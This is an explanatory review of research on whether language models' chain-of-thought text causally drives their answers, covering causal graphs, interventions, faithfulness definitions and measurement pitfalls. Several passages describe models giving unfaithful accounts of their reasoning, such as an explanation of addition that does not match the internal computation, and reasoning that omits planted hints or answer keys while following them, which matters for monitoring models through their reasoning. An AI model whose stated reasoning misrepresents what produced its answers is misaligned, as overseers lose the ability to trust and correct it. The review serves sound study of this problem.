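# Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Cause a Language Model's Answers? The Causal Studies and Their Designs

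## The causal question and the terms it needs

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes between a question and its final answer. *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (Tan, 2023) gives an example. A raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 more fruit growing singly, and the model has to give the total. It writes that the clusters hold 6 × 20 = 120 raspberries and that 120 + 67 = 187, then answers 187. The model may have used the 120 to reach 187, as a reader would naturally suppose, but the text does not show that it did, because the model could have reached 187 another way and written the same lines.

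Some models write a chain of thought when the user prompts them with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" or with worked examples. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models write one by default because their developers trained them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length before answering. Many researchers then treat the text as evidence about the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers rest part of their method, or a safety argument, on the text being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, the count was 14 of 35. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), reading the reasoning is an informative way to monitor a model only if the reasoning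 causally shapes the output.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the tokens before it. When it writes the final 187, its input contains both the question and the reasoning text. The number may come from the last line of the reasoning, from the 6, the 20 and the 67 in the question, or from both.

Discussions of chain of thought often treat three questions as one: whether asking for reasoning changes the answer, whether the content of the reasoning text changes it, and whether the text describes the process that produced the answer. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Tan points to earlier experiments in which models did better when the prompt asked for an explanation *after* the answer. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the explanations could not have affected the answers. The prompt must have helped in some other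 way, perhaps by moving the model towards patterns from training material that contains worked solutions. Asking for reasoning before the answer could help in the same way, whatever the reasoning contained.

### Three variables and an intervention

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Z for the instruction, which includes the question, X for the reasoning text, and Y for the answer. An arrow from Z to X means that the model writes its reasoning in response to the question. An arrow from X to Y means that the reasoning influences the answer, and an arrow from Z to Y means that the question influences the answer without passing through the reasoning. A language model's architecture allows all three influences, so experiments are needed to find out which of them matter on a given task. Bao and colleagues sort models by the arrows they detect.

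Such a graph, together with a rule for each variable, is a structural causal model. The rules here are x = f(z, u) for the text and y = g(z, x, v) for the answer, where u and v are the random draws that pick each token. Judea Pearl points out in *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010) that the strong assumptions in a graph are its missing arrows, since an arrow only allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero. Leaving out the arrow from Z to Y means assuming that no change to the question would alter the answer as long as the reasoning text stayed the same. For example, if 67 is replaced by 80 in the raspberry question and the text that ends in 187 is kept, the model should still answer 187.

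An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value. In Pearl's definition, it replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. An experimenter can do this almost literally with a language model by typing a reasoning text into its input where the model's own text would have been. Tan changed the 120 in the raspberry text to 206 and let the model continue from there. If the rest follows from the altered text, the answer is 206 + 67 = 273. If the answer is still 187, the altered number had no effect on it.

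### Treatment effect, direct effect, indirect effect

The average treatment effect is the mean change an intervention causes in an outcome. Bao and colleagues hold the question fixed and compute it as E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z). Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 187 in 95 of 100 runs with its own reasoning and in 20 of 100 runs with the 206 text. If 187 scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the effect is 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75. Pearl's formula compares two interventions, E(Y | do(x′)) − E(Y | do(x)), which here would mean comparing the 206 text with an equally artificial insertion that contains 120. The effect of inserting a text at all then cancels out.

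Both formulas average scores, so the result over a large set of questions can be zero if the intervention corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. The flip rate counts both kinds of change because it is the share of cases in which the final answer changes at all.

Direct and indirect effects concern a change of question, and the routes by which that change reaches the answer. The standard definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that Pearl first presented in 2001. Let z₀ be the question with 67 single raspberries and z₁ the same question with 80. Write X(z₀) and X(z₁) for the reasoning texts that the model produces for each, and Y(z, x) for its answer to question z after text x. Each effect is a difference from the starting point, E[Y(z₀, X(z₀))], which is 187:

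- The total effect uses E[Y(z₁, X(z₁))]. The question changes and the model writes whatever it then writes. The answer goes from 187 to 200, an effect of 13.
- The direct effect uses E[Y(z₁, X(z₀))]. The question now contains 80, but the text still adds 67.
- The indirect effect uses E[Y(z₀, X(z₁))]. The question still contains 67, but the text adds 80.

What comes out depends on how the model gets its final number. Three imaginary models make the point:

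| Source of the final number | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total in the reasoning text | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| A fresh calculation from the question | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Whichever of the two totals is larger | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The last row is contrived, but it shows why one cannot simply read a percentage "due to the reasoning" from such figures. Pearl proves that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but they need not in other models. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from z₁ back to z₀. In the last row, the reverse direct effect is 0 because the text already contains the larger total, so the total effect is 13 − 0 = 13.

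Pearl calls these effects *natural* because the text stays at what the model would have written anyway. A *controlled* direct effect holds the text at a value the experimenter chooses, and its size can depend on that choice. For example, a model might take its answer from the reasoning text if the text contains one, and otherwise calculate it from the question. Its natural direct effect is 0, but its controlled direct effect is 13 when the text is set to a row of dots. Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because researchers would have to test the same patients both with and without the treatment. Language models don't have this problem because researchers can run them any number of times from the same starting point.

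Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, apply the scheme to general-knowledge questions. In one pair, the first question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the second is whether he is similar to Neptune. The reasoning for the second question concludes that Poseidon and Neptune have much in common. If giving the model this reasoning with the Vulcan question switches its answer to yes, the switch is an indirect effect.

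### Why correct reasoning beside correct answers proves little

Tan found that the models' correct answers correlated closely with correct reasoning. This would happen if the models used their reasoning, but Tan notes that it would also happen if some process inside the model produced both the text and the answer, and neither influenced the other. Easy questions would then yield good reasoning and correct answers, hard questions would yield bad reasoning and wrong answers, and the correlation could be arbitrarily strong. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a single consistent chain fits step-by-step reasoning and after-the-fact explanation equally well, so it defines a stricter test in which the reasoning step no longer agrees with the question.

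There is some evidence for the common cause. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models on four kinds of two-option question. They used a linear classifier to predict each model's eventual answer from its internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task outside logical deduction. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped accuracy most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

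Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations along the classifier's direction while the model wrote. Answers often flipped, and in many cases the reasoning changed to support the new answer. One model, for instance, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the answer flipped even though the stated premises stayed true. Changing one internal quantity therefore changed both the text and the answer. Because the push continued throughout the writing, the experiment doesn't show how much of the change in the answer came through the altered text, though the cases with true premises suggest that some of it did not. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats real models as most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, which seems the sensible default.

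A text that only shares a cause with the answer still helps to predict it, so Jia and Mu's condition on monitoring is too strict when prediction is the goal. The condition is right for a reader who expects that correcting the text would correct the answer.

Sampling many reasoning texts for the same prompt also holds the common cause fixed. The model's internal state before the first reasoning token depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every sample, and if the answers systematically follow the texts, the texts are causing the difference. But a model heading for the answer 187 will hardly ever write 6 × 20 = 206 on its own, so the informative comparison seldom occurs unless an experimenter arranges it.

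### Necessity and sufficiency

A reasoning text is necessary if the model's answer would change without it. A capable model may well still answer 187 after someone deletes the raspberry reasoning, which would mean the text was not necessary. A reasoning text is sufficient if the model gives the answer the text leads to when someone inserts it where the model would not have written it. The same model may answer 273 after someone inserts the 206 text, which would make that text sufficient.

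Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn this into probabilities, following Pearl. With y as the correct answer, x as the reasoning text under study and x′ as an alternative to it, their two quantities are, in the letters of the graph:

- Sufficiency: P(Y under do(X = x) is y, given that the answer was wrong with x′).
- Necessity: P(Y under do(X = x′) is not y, given that the answer was right with x).

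For necessity, x′ is the original text with one step corrupted and the later steps regenerated. This choice is debatable because a corrupted step can lead a model to a wrong answer even if it could have answered correctly without the original step. The definition would then count the original step as necessary.

Cox and colleagues' results show that deleting a model's reasoning and corrupting it can have very different effects. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer, more than half flipped for every model on one of the tasks, spotting anachronisms. This was also the task on which reasoning contributed least to accuracy.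 A researcher who only corrupted the text would have concluded that the models relied on it, the opposite of what deletion alone would have suggested. Jia and Mu make the same distinction between whether a model needs its reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested by cutting the text short, and whether a wrong text constrains what comes after it.

### Influence and faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning text describes the process that produced the answer. A text can influence the answer without being faithful. Suppose the raspberry question includes a remark that a friend counted 197. The model writes 6 × 20 = 130 and 130 + 67 = 197, and answers 197. The answer may depend entirely on the text, so that correcting the arithmetic there would change the answer back to 187. The text is still unfaithful, because it leaves out the friend's remark, which produced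 the error.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful text. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that negating one can change the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasons given. The text must be complete, meaning it states every critical cause. The raspberry text with the friend's remark fails this condition. The reasoning must also be sound, meaning correct, but they apply this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly and report it truthfully. Interventions on the text give evidence about relevance and dependence, but completeness needs other evidence.

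Some of that evidence comes from a study, cited by Barez and colleagues, that traced the internal features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, while it added 36 and 59. Some of these features acted like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. The example therefore shows an unfaithful explanation but does not test whether reasoning written before an answer causes it.

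In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning written before the answer. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and measured the model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step. In two models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, texts that did not acknowledge the cue still often raised confidence in the cued option step by step. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, some texts acknowledged the cue, but confidence was high from the start and hardly changed. The rise in confidence is good evidence that reasoning can influence an answer without being faithful. The steady confidence in QwQ-32B is weaker evidence that reasoning can be faithful without influencing the answer, because altering a text that adds nothing to the model's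 confidence might still have changed the answer.

Papers define "faithful" reasoning differently. *CASE* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the question influences the answer only through the reasoning text, though it concedes that a model needs the question to interpret that text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) takes a similar view and treats a hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning as a sign of a direct shortcut. But an unmentioned hint can still act through the reasoning, as the friend's 197 could have acted entirely through the false 130. *RFEval* (2026) requires both a consistent line of argument and causal influence, and it counts influence as present if either the answer or the subsequent reasoning changes its stance. A model can therefore pass the influence part of that test without changing its answer.

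A faithful text may still be of little use to the person or program reading it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested a model that looks for security flaws in code. Neutralising an internal direction associated with the model's statement that a flaw exists changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step corresponds to something in the computation. A panel of three language models then graded the same model's analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The panel's grade was exactly right in 42% of cases, below the 53% it would have scored by marking every analysis "correct".

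## Separating the reasoning text from the final answer

To measure how a reasoning text affects an answer, a researcher has to decide which words are the reasoning and which are the answer. The model writes both in one stream, and the reasoning often includes the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from algebra. In an imaginary population, 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the population has at least four. It multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2%, and ends its reasoning with "The correct answer is choice (D)." The researchers then ask for the answer, and the model replies (D).

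The model may simply copy that reply from the sentence before it. If a researcher corrupts the multiplication but leaves the closing sentence alone, the model will probably still reply (D), and the multiplication will seem to have had no effect. If the researcher instead changes only the closing sentence to name (B), and the model replies (B), the reasoning will seem to control the answer completely, although the model may have used only that one letter. Both conclusions come from counting the closing sentence as reasoning. A researcher who counts it as part of the answer would have to remove it before either test.

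Some studies split the output at a fixed piece of text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses the word "Answer:". Reasoning models mark the end of their thinking, which makes the boundary easier to find, but the thinking may already state the answer, and many models then write a second, tidier solution. When Jia and Mu tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they altered steps in this second solution but not in the thinking before it. The model followed the injected errors less often than two ordinary models did, which Jia and Mu attribute to self-checking learned in training. However, if the unaltered thinking was still in the input, the model could also have taken the right answer from there.

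### Obtaining the answer

Lanham and colleagues ask for the answer in a new turn of the conversation: "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" They write the start of the reply themselves, up to an opening bracket, and record the probability of each option letter. Jia and Mu object that a new turn lets a model solve the problem again from the question. The objection is serious if the model can write freely in that turn. In Lanham and colleagues' version, the model has to give the letter immediately, so it can redo only as much of the problem as it can without writing anything down.

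Other researchers append a cue to the reasoning itself. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, cut the text after a given step and add "The final result is". Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, close a reasoning model's thinking at the chosen point, open a field named "answer" and let the model write a single token. A cue stops the model from writing more reasoning, but Boppana and colleagues note that the model can still gather information from all the earlier text while it processes the cue. Cues may also disrupt small models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers were much less accurate than a classifier's predictions from the model's activations. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the cause is the abrupt ending, which the model would not have written itself.

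With free continuation, the researcher lets the model keep writing until it reaches an answer, which a program then extracts. Jia and Mu prefer this method because it doesn't prompt the model to reason afresh, although the model can still do so. In many of their runs, the model ignored the altered step and still reached the right answer, which it must have worked out from the question or from earlier, unaltered steps. The question normally stays in the input under all three methods, which differ mainly in how much the model can write before it answers.

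That difference can decide the result. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, had stronger models write reasoning texts, cut each text into ten parts, and gave weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the weaker model had to answer immediately after a cue, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first. The figures here are for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and count only runs in which the stronger model was right and the weaker one became right at some point. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came once the text they were given contained the answer, whereas 88.11% came before the text contained it when they could continue the reasoning.

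The continuations show that the weaker models could build on the partial texts, although the immediate answers alone might suggest that the texts were useless until they gave the answer away. The percentages may not apply to a model reading its own text, because here one model was reading another's. Still, the gap between the immediate-answer and continuation conditions is too large to ignore when comparing studies that use different methods.

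Free continuation also requires a way to extract the final answer from the text. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, uses a typical rule for arithmetic problems. The program looks for a boxed answer, then for the words "the answer is", then for an equals sign and a number at the end of a line. If it finds none of these, it takes the last number in the response. If a response ended with "187 raspberries, of which 67 grew singly", the first three checks would find no match, and the program would record 67 instead of 187.

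Errors in extracting the final answer can look like effects of an intervention. Two people checked a sample of Jia and Mu's results by hand and found 18 cases that the program had wrongly scored as errors, all on tasks whose answers are words or option letters. In 15 of them the program had picked up a stray letter "A", and in three it had found no answer. In a small random sample from the same group of tasks, the program counted 11 of 25 continuations as wrong, while the two people counted 6. The automatic scores therefore overstated how often the altered steps misled the model.

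An alteration can also end the reasoning by accident. Jia and Mu inserted sentences that firmly asserted a wrong answer into arithmetic solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote nothing in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the inserted sentence as the final answer. They scored these empty continuations as errors but kept them out of their main figures, because stopping there is poor evidence that the model used the sentence in its reasoning.

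### Answer leakage

Cheng and colleagues define answer leakage as the first point where the text states the correct final answer. For AIME, a program searches the text for the correct number standing alone. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it will sometimes detect the answer too early, because a number such as 12 can appear as an intermediate value long before the model proposes it as the answer. Early detections would inflate the 94.5% and lower the 88.11%, so the second figure is safer.

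String matching works badly when an answer can take several forms. Cheng and colleagues had another language model find the first complete statement of the correct answer for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They told the model not to solve the problem or combine hints from separate passages. Its labels matched their own in all 50 cases they checked for each set.

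Leakage explained less here. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the answer appeared in the text, probably because the weaker models had already learned many of the facts. The share was 40.1% on ZebraLogic, but an answer there is a whole grid of assignments, and the text can reveal most of it without containing the full grid. When the weaker models first gave a correct immediate answer, the text contained 82.8% of the grid on average. With free continuation, the average was 37.7%. A single leakage point therefore misses much of what the text reveals about an answer with several parts.

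Boppana and colleagues use a looser rule, in which a language model reads the partial reasoning and names the option that the text favours, or outputs "N/A" if it favours none. Discussing an option does not count as favouring it, but a phrase such as "this seems correct" does. The rule also covers wrong answers, which makes it better suited to causal experiments, because a model can copy a wrong answer from its reasoning as easily as a right one.

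How early leakage happens matters for any experiment that cuts or edits a text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, counted how often the answer first appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. For 935 mathematics problems, the rate was 26.6% when the model wrote without seeing the answer and 47.4% when it was shown the answer and asked to write reasoning that leads to it. (They use "answer leakage" to mean this second setup, not the early appearance of the answer.) The second rate fell to 36.0% when the model was also told to derive the result first.

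Lee and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, without showing it any answers. In 38.7% of its reasoning texts, its final answer appeared in the first fifth. Some of these appearances may be coincidental, as with AIME. Even so, when an experimenter cuts off such texts halfway and the model's answer stays the same, the remaining half will often already contain that answer.

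### Masking a shortcut in the input

The answer can also be available outside the reasoning. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, gave a small model 1,000 grade-school word problems, each with a private note containing the correct answer, and told it to write an explanation as if it had worked the answer out. They then cut the explanation off at several points and asked the model for an answer. With only the first 10% of the explanation, the model was right in 99.7% of cases.

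The note was still in the input, so this result doesn't establish that the explanation gives its conclusion away at the start. Shen and colleagues repeated the test with the same partial explanations but without the note. Accuracy at the 10% point fell to 12.6%, close to the 11.3% for explanations that the model had written without a note. With no explanation, accuracy was 99.8% with the note and 11.6% without it. In one problem, the answer was four bottles of sunscreen. With the note visible, the model answered 4 at every cut. Without it, the model answered 8 after a quarter of the same explanation, 5 after three quarters, and 4 only after the full text.

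The same confusion can arise in any experiment that puts a hint in the prompt and then cuts the reasoning short. If the hint stays in, the experiment measures what the model can answer from the whole prompt and the partial reasoning together, so the hint has to be removed to measure what the reasoning adds to the question. However, reasoning written with the hint in view may read oddly without it. Removing the hint also doesn't show that it had no effect on the original answer, because the hint may have shaped that answer without making it recoverable from the opening of the reasoning.

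### What counts as a change

Researchers must also decide what to record about the answer. In the tests just described, Shen and colleagues score whether it is correct. Lanham and colleagues record whether it matches the answer the model gave with its full, unaltered reasoning. Others predict which answer an intervention should produce and count switches to it. The table applies these measures to invented answers to the raspberry problem, where the correct total is 187 and the altered text leads to 273.

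| Answer before | Answer after | Change in correctness | Counts as a flip | Switch to predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 187 | 0 | No | No |
| 187 | 273 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 187 | 190 | −1 | Yes | No |
| 197 | 187 | +1 | Yes | No |
| 197 | 190 | 0 | Yes | No |

Accuracy can stay the same even when the flip rate is high. In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before the intervention. Afterwards, 20 right answers have become wrong and 20 wrong answers have become right. Accuracy is still 60%, but 40 answers have changed, so the flip rate is 40%.

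*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of models that revise their own answers, sets out the arithmetic. The change in accuracy is the number of wrong-to-right switches minus the number of right-to-wrong switches, divided by the number of questions. It also equals

(1 − A) × R − A × H,

where A is the accuracy before the intervention, R is the share of wrong answers that become right, and H is the share of right answers that become wrong. In the example, R is 20/40, or 50%, and H is 20/60, or about 33%. The two terms are both 0.2 and cancel.

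If the same two rates applied to a model that started at 90%, its accuracy would fall by 25 points. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) concludes that changes in accuracy from different starting points are comparable only if one also knows both rates. When accuracy starts at 95%, it falls if more than one in 19 right answers become wrong, even if every wrong answer becomes right. The choice of questions also affects which results are comparable. Jia and Mu alter only texts that led to correct answers, so every flip in their data is a loss and the flip rate equals the fall in accuracy. A flip rate over all questions also counts changes to answers that were already wrong, so it can differ from the fall in accuracy.

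A flip can also come from two different failures. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines reasoning models that change their answers under pressure in a conversation. Sometimes the reasoning goes wrong, and sometimes it reaches the right answer but the model then writes a different one. Both failures count equally toward the flip rate, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to record the answer the reasoning text reaches as well as the one the model gives.

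Measuring an answer's probability can reveal effects too small to change the answer. Zhao and colleagues measure the probability of the model's original answer after they alter a step, as part of a score for the causal effect of single steps. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would count even if the answer stayed the same. They use the same cue to obtain the answers before and after the alteration, so the cue cannot account for the difference. However, the probability of the original answer does not show which other answer became more probable.

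In another part of their experiment, Shen and colleagues put a wrong answer in the private note, always the correct number plus one. The model's accuracy fell to 61.3%, from 78.2% without a note, and 272 of its 387 incorrect responses gave exactly the planted number. These matches are strong evidence that the note affected the answers. A fall in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because a confusing note could cause errors of any kind. Off-by-one errors are common in arithmetic, so the best comparison would be how often the model gives the same number without the note. When a question has only two options, matching the planted answer adds no evidence, because any change of answer must be a switch to it.

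### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Because models pick tokens by random draws, two runs on the same question can end in different answers without any intervention. A number called the temperature sets how random the draws are. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) labelled a problem as a flip if the model answered it wrong once without a hint and changed its answer with one. When a Llama model tried the labelled problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the hint's apparent effects may have been due to chance.

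The remedy is to rerun the experiment without the edit and subtract the share of answers that change anyway. If 40 of 100 answers change after an edit and 15 of 100 change in a rerun with the original text, the edit accounts for 25 percentage points. The rerun has to repeat every random stage. If the model continues writing after the edited step, the control should cut the original text at the same place, put the original step back and let the model continue from there. Requesting another answer from the same finished text is not enough. Cheng and colleagues found in a pilot that five such requests agreed in 96.44% of cases, so nearly all the variation must come from generating the reasoning.

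Subtracting the rate at which unedited runs disagree can hide an edit's effect. Suppose the model answers a question A half the time and B half the time, but always answers B after an edit. Two unedited runs disagree half the time, and so do an edited run and an unedited one. The subtraction therefore gives zero, although the edit has raised the probability of B from 50% to 100%. Repeating each condition many times and comparing the shares of each answer would reveal the effect.

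Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness, but Mehta warns that the outputs of some commercial interfaces still vary. Mehta's comparison used a temperature of 0.7 for answers with reasoning and zero for direct answers, so some of the differences between them may be random. The results may also have a larger problem, because the share of reasoning texts whose answer differed from Claude Opus 4.5's direct answer rose from 27.0% with one sampled text per question to 89.1% with five. Sampling more texts should make the estimate more precise but should not triple it, so the jump probably reflects a fault or a change in the measurement.

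*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) lists the lack of repeated runs as a limitation of its comparisons at temperature 1. As a control, *Thought Branches* (2025) inserts sentences at random positions as well as at positions that seem causally important, which shows how much of an effect comes from inserting any sentence at all.

### Effects of format

A rerun does not help when the intervention also changes the form of the task. Cox and colleagues removed reasoning in two ways. They measured accuracy without reasoning by using worked examples that contained none. In their ellipsis test, which measured how often answers changed, they kept the examples with reasoning and added "So the best answer is:" after the ellipsis. They expect the ellipsis test to be easier because the model can still learn from the reasoning in the examples. A difference between the two results would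 therefore not be purely an effect of the model's own text.

Answer options can also hide an effect. Lanham and colleagues altered the television problem so that the reasoning arrived at 6%, which was not an option. The model chose 4.67%, and they report that models in this position often pick the nearest option, although the original answer, 7.2%, was slightly nearer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the altered reasoning had led to a different number.

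Strict formats create the opposite problem, because a model may have the right solution but lose credit for how it writes it. A rough check by Cheng and colleagues suggests this happened on ZebraLogic, where the program accepts only a complete grid in a fixed format.

### When the reasoning is hidden or locked

All experiments that edit a text require access to the text the model reads. Many commercial services show only a summary of a reasoning model's thinking, or nothing, and some do not accept an edited version. Editing a summary does not change the reasoning the model used to produce its answer, and a leakage point found in the summary may not match the one in the original. If the service shows a separate explanation after the hidden reasoning, editing that explanation leaves the hidden reasoning intact, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret.

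Telling a model to leave out its reasoning may also fail to stop it from reasoning. Mehta, who tested models from four companies through a commercial interface, asked for "ONLY the final numeric answer, no explanation." This instruction limits what the model shows, but a model that can think in hidden text first may still have reasoned at length. If it did, a matching answer with and without visible reasoning would not be evidence that reasoning was unnecessary.

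For this reason, researchers who cut or edit reasoning mostly work with models whose weights are public, such as the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS models that Boppana and colleagues used. With a closed model, they can still change the prompt, as Shen and colleagues did with the wrong answer in the note, and count how often the final answer changes accordingly. That measures the total effect of the change, but without control over the reasoning text, they cannot tell how much of the effect passed through it.

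## Comparing answers with and without a request for reasoning

The simplest causal experiment on chain of thought is to give a model the same questions with and without a request to reason and compare its accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples before each question. In one condition the examples contained only questions and answers, and in the other they also had a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that includes the raspberry question, Google's PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without the reasoning and 56.9% with it. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used no examples and added "Let's think step by step" after each question. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on the same problems rose from 10.4%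 to 40.7%.

Because the researchers set the prompt themselves and kept the model and the questions the same, these gains are causal effects. However, they are effects of the whole request, which changes at least five things:

- The input contains new words, either an instruction or worked examples, and these can affect the answer even if the model makes no use of its own reasoning.
- The response has a different format, so a program may find the answer more or less easily.
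- More tokens stand between the question and the answer.
- The model does more computation before it answers, because it processes each of those tokens.
- The tokens have content, such as the 120 raspberries in the clusters, which the model can use later.

The experiment measures the total effect of the request, including any effect that doesn't pass through the reasoning text. For example, one model might copy its answer from the last line of its reasoning, while another might calculate the answer afresh, but more carefully because of the request. If accuracy rose from 40% to 80% in both models, the results would not show this difference. Correcting a mistake in the reasoning text would show it, because the first model's answer would then be corrected and the second's would stay the same.

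Answer format alone can produce a large apparent gain from requesting reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tested StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with two cues for obtaining the answer. With a cue written for yes-or-no questions, the request raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the plain cue "The answer is", accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing would score far above 12.7%, so without the request the model must often have written something that the scoring program could not read as the right yes or no.

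Adding words to the prompt does not by itself raise accuracy, at least in arithmetic. On another set of word problems, Kojima and colleagues measured accuracy of 17.7% with no added phrase, 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", 57.5% with "Let's think" and 78.7% with "Let's think step by step". The helpful phrases also changed what the model wrote, so these results don't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text the model wrote.

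### Where the request helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Asking for reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, accuracy averaged 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. They found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They don't count the 0.7-point difference as a success for reasoning, because a fair comparison would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

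On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from requesting reasoning came from cases with an equals sign in the question or the response. This is good evidence that the gain comes mostly from mathematical problems. But the request can cause the model to write an equals sign, so the researchers were partly sorting cases by something the request had changed. Sorting by the question alone would avoid this problem.

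Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from calculation. For word problems, the model first wrote a Python program as a plan. Then either the model answered immediately, the model worked through the program step by step, or an interpreter ran it. On many of the datasets, the plan alone did not account for most of the gain from reasoning. The model usually had to write out the calculation too to get most of it, and the interpreter did better still in most settings. The plan was already a relevant text of some length, so the further gain from writing out the calculation suggests that the intermediate results in particular matter. The evidence for this is fairly strong for arithmetic, where the model would otherwise have to do all the steps internally.

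These findings come from models that reason when prompted, and they may not apply to models with a built-in reasoning mode. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) ran the same models with reasoning on and off on 1,500 cases, which they had to sort into five astronomical classes. Reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model, although the task is not obviously mathematical. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted the answers of individual survey respondents, turning reasoning on changed accuracy by at most two points. But the spread of Gemma 4's predictions rose from 0.83 to 0.93 of its target value, so reasoning changed the answers in a way that a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed.

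### Explanations placed after the answer

Wei and colleagues ran a control in which each worked example gave the answer first and the reasoning second. The reasoning in the examples could still help, because the model read it before answering. The reasoning that the model itself went on to write could not. Two other controls put something else before the answer: the equation for the problem, or a row of dots with as many characters as that equation. These are the accuracies, in percent, for Google's LaMDA 137B:

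| Content of the worked examples | GSM8K | Easier word problems (MAWPS) | Plausibility of sports sentences | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 99.6 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 50.2 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |

In the coin task, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. Putting the reasoning after the answer removed almost the whole gain on this task and most or all of it on the others. For this model and these tasks, then, the gain depended on the model writing something before it answered, rather than on reading good examples.

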